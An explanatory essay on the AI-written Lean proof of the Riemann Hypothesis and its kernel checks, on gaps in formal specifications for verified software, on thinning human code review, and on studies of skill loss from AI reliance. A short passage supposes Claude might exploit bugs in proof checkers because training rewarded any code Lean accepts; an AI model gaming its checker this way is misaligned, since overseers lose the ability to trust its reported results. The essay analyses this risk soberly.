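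Rubinstein used Alpöge's archive to repeat the four main checks on Waterloo's servers: the compilation, the axiom audit, the replay through Lean's kernel and a run of nanoda. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four had finished without errors by 21 November. He also scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

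### Runs that took longer

Some checks did not succeed at first. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 returned neither a pass nor a fail because they did not support one type in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. A newer version of con-ron presumably did too, since the joint statement lists con-ron among the programs that checked the proof.

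Two of Sutherland's runs were still unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026): the complete Comparator run and the check of the full export by Lean's official kernel, which is much slower than nanoda or con-leche because it uses a single thread. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Someone else may have finished that check earlier, or the communities may have been counting the file-by-file replay, which had finished on the first day.

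Nobody has since reported a rejection. The point also matters less now, because Lean's kernel has accepted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein's team completed that Comparator run on 26 November.

### What could still be wrong

Understanding AI says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. The same invalid proof would also have to exploit a bug in every program. Ramana Kumar's invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture did this with two programs. At least five programs accepted the Riemann proof, and con-leche comes with a proof of its own soundness.

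Claude might in principle have found such an exploit by accident, or because training rewarded it for any code that Lean accepts. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He works on Lean and follows these bugs closely, though his experience doesn't rule out the possibility.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, so the system that helped find the proof also ran programs that checked it. Readers don't have to rely on Claude's report of the results, though, because Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a similar processor can repeat the con-leche run in a few minutes.

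Set theory is the remaining assumption, and the Riemann Hypothesis relies on it less than many theorems do. If the hypothesis were false, some whole number would violate Lagarias's inequality, and a finite calculation would prove the violation. Lean's rules can express that calculation, so they would prove both the hypothesis and its negation. Therefore, if the rules are consistent and the proof obeys them, the hypothesis is true. A person who doubts that the infinite sets behind Lean's logic exist can still accept the result, as long as assuming them leads to no contradiction.

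On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, warned that experts would still have to confirm that the Lean proof proved the right theorem. They did so within a day, but they could not explain why the theorem is true. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reported that nobody yet understood how the proof worked.

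### The argument in outline

People began to map the proof on the first day. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into 14 components and describes three stages: an estimate about primes, an analytic argument that turns the estimate into information about zeros, and a symmetry argument.

The estimate concerns a sum over primes and their powers up to y, in which each power n of a prime p contributes log p · (y/n − 1). The Riemann Hypothesis implies that this sum, minus y·log y plus (1 + γ)·y, always lies within about 0.046·√y of log 2π, which is about 1.838. For y = 10, the values of n are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the result is about 1.861. It differs from log 2π by about 0.023, and the bound is about 0.146.

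If a zero had real part 0.6, for example, the difference would keep alternating between positive and negative values whose size grows roughly like y^0.6. It would eventually exceed an upper limit only slightly larger than √y. The proof establishes such a limit for suitable combinations of these sums on intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. The analytic argument shows that this is enough to exclude every zero with real part between ½ and 1. The zeta function's zeros with real part between 0 and 1 are symmetric about ½, so none can have real part between 0 and ½ either.

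The estimate is the hard part. Its proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts (which turn one automorphic form into another) and deep results from algebraic number theory. The two later stages are more familiar. Two kernels separately checked that the estimate implies the Riemann Hypothesis, so a number theorist who wants to learn the proof can rely on that implication and concentrate on the estimate.

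The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, according to an analysis that ITHome describes. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including many well-established theories that nobody had put into Mathlib.

### Explaining the proof after it has been certified

Rubinstein has been writing an account of the proof for human readers, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. It deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from two estimates for Dirichlet characters and a main inequality, which gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. He proves the two estimates from published theorems, but he reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and does not prove any of them outright. The draft is a useful guide to the structure of the argument, but it leaves the hardest mathematics in the Lean code.

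People also have to read such drafts. At four pages an hour, the rate assumed for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, 265 pages would take about 66 hours, and the text may change faster than anyone can read it. At least readers already know that the hypothesis is true and that a complete argument exists. If a step seems wrong, they can look for the corresponding theorem in the code to see what Lean checked.

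Alpöge first claimed that a written version of the original proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and gave this as his reason for not posting it. Three days later he said the number was a joke. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge as saying that most of the material was probably unnecessary. At four pages an hour, reading it all would still take 15,000 hours, or more than eight working years.

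In a project called rh-trim, volunteers tried to shorten the code by removing theorems that the final result didn't use. This cut only about 8%, and ITHome reports that the shortened version never compiled. So the excess was mostly in the arguments, and someone would have to rewrite them to make the proof much shorter.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, also of Anthropic, released a rewritten proof that he and colleagues had made with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines of code and an edition of about 300,000 lines that includes documentation and a guide for readers. Sernau said he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for parts he could simplify, and then condensed it again. This let him remove repetition that spanned many files. In some places he needed new arguments, including one that avoids a section about Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem in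 number theory.

The kernel checks every version and would reject a rewrite that broke the argument, so Claude could attempt drastic rewrites without much risk to the result. Nobody had to reread the statements of the five theorems, because they are identical to the originals. If a conventional paper changed this much, the whole proof would have to go back to referees.

Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition within a day. All six kernels that Comparator ran accepted it after five hours. The team's cluster didn't allow Comparator's protective sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on. The compact edition also needs far less computing power. ITHome says an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in one to two hours.

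| Version | Lines of code | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17.4 million | 48,000 hours |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 | 830 hours |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 | 210 hours |

ITHome estimated that a written version of the compact proof would need fewer than 1,300 pages by scaling down Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages, which was a joke, in proportion to the number of lines. Starting from 60,000 pages instead, the same calculation gives about 310. That is probably too low, since compact code contains more mathematics per line and Rubinstein's incomplete draft already has 265 pages. Even so, a complete account of one or two thousand pages now seems plausible, and a group of specialists could divide that among themselves.

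No mathematician has yet read Sernau's proof through. He stressed this himself, along with the fact that the proof had passed only machine checks and had no accompanying paper. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people mainly gave direction and advice. The documentation could therefore contain a wrong explanation that machine checks would not detect.

Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt the usefulness of proofs that nobody can understand. The objection is still fair, but it seemed much stronger when the proof had 17 million lines. Sernau's rewrite shows that the length of an AI-written proof is a poor guide to how complicated the mathematics is. An author can now get a proof accepted by a checker first and look for a clear version afterwards, if someone is willing to pay for that work. One user told ITHome's readers that he had reconstructed about 70% of the argument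 in 35,000 lines with a $100 ChatGPT subscription before Anthropic finished first. His claim is unconfirmed, but if it is roughly right, an individual could do much of this work.

### Masullo's manuscript and the Clay prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another claimed proof, by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher there. Masullo says he spent twelve years on it and used no AI. In the 940-page manuscript, he also claims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Vakil had planned to host him for a year while Masullo improved the text, according to Clubic. Masullo himself says the text is far from ready and has a number of problems, according to thezvi.

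Masullo's proof has no Lean version, so mathematicians have to check it by reading. At four pages an hour, this would take one reader 235 hours, not counting the time needed to resolve each difficulty. Claude's Lean proof shows that Masullo's conclusion about the zeta function is correct, but this does little to show that his argument is correct, because a wrong argument can reach a true conclusion. If his proof is correct, mathematicians would have an argument that at least one person understands from beginning to end, and perhaps ideas that are absent from Claude's.

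Neither proof is eligible yet for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. According to Clubic, a proof must appear in a scientific journal, remain published for two years, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge has promised to write a proper paper. If a journal published it at the end of 2027, he could not qualify before the end of 2029.

The waiting period makes sense for a written proof, because referees overlook mistakes that later readers may find. It adds little certainty about a theorem that several proof checkers have accepted, but it gives mathematicians time to explain the proof, simplify it and decide who deserves credit for its ideas. Assigning credit may be complicated, since thezvi traces the start of Alpöge's timeline to an OpenAI result announced on 6 October.

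### Why one day was enough

The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills code, which was about a million lines long, took 15 days and had to check its definitions. The Riemann code was 17 times as long, but people needed to read far less of it, because its statement of the hypothesis fits on a few lines and experts had finished vetting that statement before Alpöge began.

Worldwide attention also helped. Dozens of people compiled the code, others ran checkers in several programming languages, and the joint statement thanks the community for its resources. An obscure theorem of the same length might have waited weeks for someone with enough computer memory to check it. Breitner had also completed con-leche only recently, and a few months earlier nobody could have run a verified checker on a Lean proof of this size.

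Few results share these conditions. Mathlib had all the necessary definitions for only 40 of the 207 *Annals* theorems that Browning and colleagues rated. If the share were the same for OpenAI's 372 families of results, about 72 would need no new definitions. Even for those, someone would have to write the formal statement and have an expert vet it. Formal Conjectures has thousands of statements ready, but some misstate the original problem. Mathlib has vetted statements of only a few famous conjectures. Probably fewer than ten open problems have a statement in Mathlib, worldwide interest and offers of free computing.

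The shorter proof suggests that vetting the theorem's formal statement matters most. A couple of mathematicians checked this proof in a few hours on ordinary equipment, with much less publicity. Shorter proofs take less computing power to check, and most proofs are far shorter than 17 million lines. But when a new theorem concerns unfamiliar objects, someone who knows what those objects are supposed to be still has to check the statement.

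## Verified software and the people who write its specifications

Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but programs rarely come with an agreed statement of what to prove. Somebody has to write a specification for each program, often while still deciding what it should do, and the specification can be as long as the code. If the author forgets a requirement, the proof won't cover it.

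Few software teams used to get far enough to worry about this, because the proofs took too much work. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which a research team verified in Isabelle. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, the engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and code, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

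### The lean-zip theorem

In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, to Lean. Leonardo de Moura describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little guidance. It wrote a readable Lean version, lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about the code. The project took about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged pull requests between 19 February and 22 April, according to an engineer's slides, *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

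This is the statement of the main theorem, with remarks added:

```lean
theorem zlib_decompressSingle_compress
    (data : ByteArray)                          -- any sequence of bytes
    (level : UInt8)                             -- any compression level
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :  -- smaller than 1 GiB
    ZlibDecode.decompressSingle
      (ZlibEncode.compress data level)          -- compress, then decompress
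        = .ok data                              -- gives back the same bytes
```

The 1 GiB size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from compression itself. The proof used a counter that limits how many steps the program may take, and the counter was sufficient for data of that size. In a later version, shown in slides published by Lean, the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

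The theorem guarantees less than a user might expect. It would still be true if `compress` and `decompressSingle` both returned their input unchanged. Such a program would save no space and couldn't read files compressed by other software. The evidence that lean-zip handles the real zlib format therefore comes from the tests and from other theorems about its parts.

To prove that a program follows a format, someone first has to turn the written standard into a formal specification. Senjak (2018) did this in Rocq, then named Coq, for Deflate, the compression method inside zlib. He found the standard hard to read and confusing in several ways. He noted that his formal version "can itself not be verified", so he tested it on a standard collection of files. A programmer who wrote a decompressor from the same document alone later published *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*. Where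 the standard leaves a case unspecified, whoever writes the formal specification has to choose a behaviour, and different people may choose differently.

### Two faults outside the proofs

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan used a Claude agent to test lean-zip for security faults. He explains in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that he first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up after reading that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. They ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

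They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. Lean as a language deserves much of the credit, because ordinary Lean code can't read past the end of an array whether or not anyone has proved it correct. But the agent did find two faults elsewhere:

- **The archive parser.** The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files believed whatever size the file claimed for its contents. A file of 156 bytes could claim to hold several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve the memory. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part.
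- **Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program then tried to read a vast amount of data into a 23-byte space. An attacker could use this to corrupt memory. It affected every version of Lean up to that date.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem. Lean's logic allows arrays of any size, but a real computer must allocate memory for them. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send other data.

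Gopinathan had described the stripped code as purely verified, including the part that handles archives, but that part turned out to have no theorems. If someone who studies proof assistants can overestimate what a project's proofs cover, so can an ordinary user who sees the word "verified".

### A sorting program that passes its specification

Sorting is a simple example of how a requirement can go missing. Suppose a specification demands only that the output be in increasing order. This program meets it:

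```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []   -- throw everything away

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=           -- no entry exceeds a later one
  List.Pairwise.nil                         -- true of the empty list
```

The program returns an empty list for every input. This meets the specification because an empty list has no entries in the wrong order, and the specification's author forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

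A sorting specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as before, which in Lean is `(sort xs).Perm xs`. Requiring only that the same numbers appear in both lists is too weak, because a program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would still pass. For lists of whole numbers, the rearrangement and ordering conditions together determine the output completely.

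The program could still be too slow to be useful, because it might try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. To rule this out, the author would also have to specify a time limit, which requires a formal model of how long each step takes.

Running time also matters for security. De Moura gives the example of an AI system that rewrites the encryption code behind secure web connections. The new code gives the right answers, but one step takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who times it could learn about the key. He says that a proof of constant-time behaviour would catch this instantly. But someone has to think to ask for that proof, because a theorem about the answers alone would not detect the leak.

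Specifications for real software can have the same gaps. The author of the ImperialViolet post wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. It builds a table with several rows for each symbol, and the specification has four conditions:

1. The table has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has the right number of rows for its frequency.
3. Every row leads to a row that exists.
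4. For each symbol in use, every row of the table can follow exactly one of that symbol's rows.

Several AI models could prove this theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The four conditions it guarantees are useful because a fast decompressor depends on all of them. But the theorem applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always failed would satisfy it. The conditions also don't fix the order of the rows, so a program that shuffled them would satisfy all four and then misread files from other compressors. The author also tested the function on three sample tables from the written standard, and these tests would expose both mistakes.

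### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Researchers studied this problem well before AI systems wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Such systems follow protocols, which are rules for keeping the copies in agreement when servers crash or messages go missing. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

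The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none. They did find 16 bugs in other places:

| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Protocols | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One server cleared its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those two steps lost data. Another ran out of stack memory when a second server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not account for memory.

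The two specification bugs did no immediate harm, but they would have let a faulty program pass. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and one of the systems, IronFleet, had a safeguard that removed the duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not regard it as part of the property they had proved. Customers would probably expect the proof to cover it, since a duplicated request could make a payment go through twice. In another system, a test for a photo-sharing program checked a condition that the previous line had already established, so it could never fail.

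Three prototypes are too few to establish a general bug rate. But the pattern resembles the one in lean-zip nine years later, where no faults were found in the proved code, only in the code around it or the software it ran on.

Fonseca and colleagues also suggest testing a specification by damaging the program on purpose and seeing whether verification fails. If someone deletes a safeguard and the program still passes verification, the specification doesn't require that safeguard. An AI system could try thousands of such changes, rewriting the proof each time, and report those that pass. People would then have to decide which matter. This could work well for finding requirements that the specification omits but the program happens to meet, though it can't reveal a requirement missing from both.

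### De Moura's case and the reply to it

De Moura argues that engineers usually know what they want to build, but that proving they have built it takes too much work. If AI removes nearly all of that work, verification stops being a burden on development. He expects that certifying aircraft or medical devices could then take weeks instead of years.

There is good evidence that proofs are getting faster to produce. The slides from Lean describe how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. The borrow checker prevents unsafe use of data. With Claude's help, Sergey completed 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, says his team is verifying code faster than they can write it.

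Sceptics usually reply that making proofs easier to produce only moves the bottleneck to the specification. De Moura largely agrees. He calls specification "the core engineering discipline" of the future, and in a slide from his March 2026 Minnesota lecture he says people must read the formal specification and confirm that it is what they meant. He differs from the sceptics mainly in expecting this to be less difficult, and says that writing a specification is easier than writing fast code.

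He also takes a shortcut by using a simple, slow program as the specification. In the lecture he gives a three-line function that applies an operation to every entry in a tree. He asked an AI system for a version that avoids deep recursion, with a proof that the results are the same, and it wrote 70 lines without supervision. Anyone who wants to know what the 70 lines compute can read the three-line function instead.

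Using a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast one works well for tasks such as sorting, where the slow version is short and obviously right. But the slow program specifies only the results, so it doesn't limit the fast version's use of time or memory or prevent it from leaking secret data. If the slow program's author misunderstood the task, the fast version will have the same mistake. For much software, such as a hospital's booking system, the hard part is deciding what should happen in unusual cases, and a simple version needs those decisions too. De Moura acknowledges part of this when he asks who decides what "correct" means for a voting system.

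Machine-written proofs probably reduce the total work of verifying software by a great deal, and people must do most of the work that remains. How much remains depends on whether they need a new specification for every program.

### One specification for 1,276 translations

With *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs tries to avoid writing specifications one at a time. The project translated all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. A translation should preserve meaning, so the same definition of correctness can apply to every statement. The team's program, rocq-dove, takes any Rocq source and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. People then have to review only rocq-dove, however many statements it processes.

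AI models translated 1,237 of the statements (97%) and proved the translations correct without help. The other 39 included six very difficult statements on which the remaining 33 depended. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, so it claims a 350-fold speed-up. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the design of rocq-dove.

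The models produced about 215,000 lines of proof for 25,000 lines of Lean. Under ordinary review, people would have had to compare all 25,000 lines with the 6,000 lines of Rocq they came from.

Even here, the definition of "correct" needed thought. The team required the parts of a statement to correspond as well as the whole. The natural definition, which calls two things equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back, is far too weak for statements because any two true statements satisfy it. As Theorem Labs notes, a translator could replace "my C++ compiler is correct" with the statement "True". Provable versions of an Erdős problem are equivalent in the same empty sense. An error in the team's definition could have affected all 1,276 results, so a shared specification deserves much more careful review than an ordinary one.

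The approach should also work for other changes meant to preserve behaviour, such as making a program faster or tidying its code. It helps less with new software, which has no earlier version to compare it with. A correct translation will also reproduce any bugs in the original.

### Cryptographic code from Rust to Lean

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, worked on software closer to everyday use. The code is part of systems that run a program and produce a short certificate that it ran correctly, so that other people needn't run it again. A bug in the underlying arithmetic could make every certificate worthless without anyone noticing. The team used tools to translate the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, then proved theorems about the translation.

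They report on eight pieces of code, including arithmetic in special number systems, polynomial evaluation, and a check that an item belongs to a large data set. For one of the eight, the only result listed is the translation into Lean.

The strongest theorem from Klaus and colleagues concerns a "folding" step, which combines two values of a polynomial into one value of a polynomial half as long. They proved that none of its 13 arithmetic operations can overflow, provided the inputs are in the permitted range, and that the result matches the definition in a public library of cryptography. But the tools could not translate the original Rust function, which was written to work with many types of number, so people rewrote its core as a simpler function. The theorem is about the simpler function. Klaus and colleagues say the two are equivalent, but the pipeline can't prove this because it can't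 translate the original.

The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about a function that decides how much each round of folding should shrink the problem. One is that the function never exceeds a set maximum, and the other is that it never overshoots the final size. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, but then the problem would never shrink. In May 2026, the public code still had `sorry` in place of proofs for the other four theorems the team had stated about this function.

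According to Klaus and colleagues, the AI provers were reliable on routine steps, such as following each branch of a program or checking simple inequalities. People still had to do the rest:

- choose the specifications and the mathematical definitions behind them;
- decide what to assume about code outside the project;
- find loop invariants, facts that stay true each time a program repeats a step;
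- prove algebraic identities that depended on picking the right results from Mathlib.

Two theorems are a small sample, and Aleph proved them in February, so some of this list may already be out of date. De Moura reports that for simpler distributed protocols, Claude Code can find most of the necessary invariants within minutes. A wrong invariant is also harmless because the proof will fail. But a proof can still succeed when the specification or an assumption is wrong, so those are the two items people can't safely hand over without checking the result.

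### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how people would cope with more specifications to read comes from ordinary code review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

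They reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI caused only part of this increase: He et al.'s main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The extra work seems to have been real, since the typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

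The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the figures work out roughly as follows:

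| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with comments rose by about two-thirds, only a little more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So each person did hardly any more careful review, although the demand for it had doubled. The data can't show whether reviewers lacked time to do more or decided that the AI review was enough.

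The company had no obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of fixes. Perhaps many of the missing comments would have made little difference. But these measures can miss faults that take months to appear, and He and colleagues don't claim to rule out a decline in quality. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

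*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which used data from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects, found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, including those with no sign of AI.

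None of this code came with formal proofs, which could spare reviewers much of the work. Lean-zip merged about ten pull requests a day. If each reviewer made three comments a month, it would have taken about 100 reviewers to comment on every pull request. But if a pull request changes only the code and its proofs, and the proofs still check, nobody has to read it to know that the theorems hold. Reviewers could concentrate on changes to the theorems, to the definitions they use, and to code that no theorem covers.

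He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. A project with formal proofs could also use software to list every function that no theorem mentions. For lean-zip, that list would have included the archive parser.

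## Experiments on whether reliance on AI weakens the skill to check

At the software company whose developers doubled their output, review fell behind because people wrote code faster than their colleagues read it. People may also get worse at checking. Experts who stop writing proofs or code might gradually lose the ability to judge them, and newcomers who learn with AI might never develop it.

Testing whether experts lose the skill to check proofs requires a different experiment from testing whether newcomers fail to develop it. For experts, researchers would measure how well they find errors without AI, have some work with AI and others without it for a year or more, and then test everyone again. For newcomers, researchers would randomly assign learners to study with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without AI. Both tests should ask people to find mistakes, since someone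 who is slow at writing proofs may still be good at spotting a false one.

Evidence on whether reliance on AI weakens the skill to check is scarce, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers an explanation. Data on AI use at work mostly show people using skills they already have rather than forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale of current AI use. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

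### Learning with AI help

The largest of the experiments tested nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in a 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and a 2025 journal article, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to the working paper, about fifty classes at a school in Turkey had four 90-minute sessions each in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. The researchers assigned each class to practise with the textbook and notes only, with an ordinary chat program that used GPT-4 (GPT Base), or with a version that gave hints but not answers (GPT Tutor).

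These are the estimated average scores out of 100:

| Practice | Score while practising | Score on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base users scored 5.4 points, or 17%, lower on the exam than students without AI. The estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor had almost no effect on exam scores, though it more than doubled practice scores.

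The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But Bastani and colleagues found that students did worse mostly because they relied on the program instead of working through the problems, and less because of its mistakes. GPT Base users also did not think they had learned less. This would matter for auditing too, because a reader who doesn't know that their judgement is weak has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

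The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment can't show how long the harm lasts. The exam also tested solving problems, not checking other people's solutions. Under other conditions, AI help can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) assigned 274 people to practice mathematics with ChatGPT's hints, a human tutor's hints or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, but the difference between the two hint groups was not significant.

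Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested skills closer to those an auditor needs. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives 17%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI completed. The score gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

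Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The result may therefore apply to experienced people learning something new as well as to beginners.

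In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) analysed results from 55 computer science students who wrote short C programs with either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for the web search group. But they answered fewer questions about their work correctly, both immediately afterwards (41% compared with 53%) and 48 hours later (39% compared with 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had apparently learned less to begin with.

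Other recent studies have similar findings. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people give up more easily and do worse on their own after AI help. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which has not been peer-reviewed. But Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python that found no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later. There is reasonable evidence that people learn less when they let AI do the work, but much less evidence that every use of AI has this effect.

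### Finding planted errors in code

Only one of these experiments had people search for errors in whole pieces of code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) recruited students, academics and professional developers, 35 of whom completed the study. Each participant wrote one short Java function alone and another with an AI chat program. For a third function, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a number off by one, and asked the participants to find them.

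| Code | Errors found | Average time | Share of marked errors that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The participants missed about one error in nine in code they had written alone, one in five in code they had written with AI, and one in three in unfamiliar code. A person who audits a machine-written formal statement is usually reading unfamiliar material. On this evidence, they will tend to be slower and miss more errors than someone checking a statement they wrote by hand, even if they have lost no skill.

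For that reason, the experiment provides little evidence about skill loss. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had written with AI. So the difference came partly from memory, and someone who forgot a function after writing it with AI might still be an excellent reviewer. The functions were also very short, and not having written the code could be much harder to make up for in a larger program.

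Using AI saved the participants about ten minutes of writing and added only 30 seconds of searching. For most everyday software that tradeoff is good, provided that tests catch the errors people miss. It is worse for a formal definition, since Lean may accept a wrong one without reporting an error. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between those who used AI and those who did not.

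### Experienced doctors when the AI is off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marked suspicious growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date.

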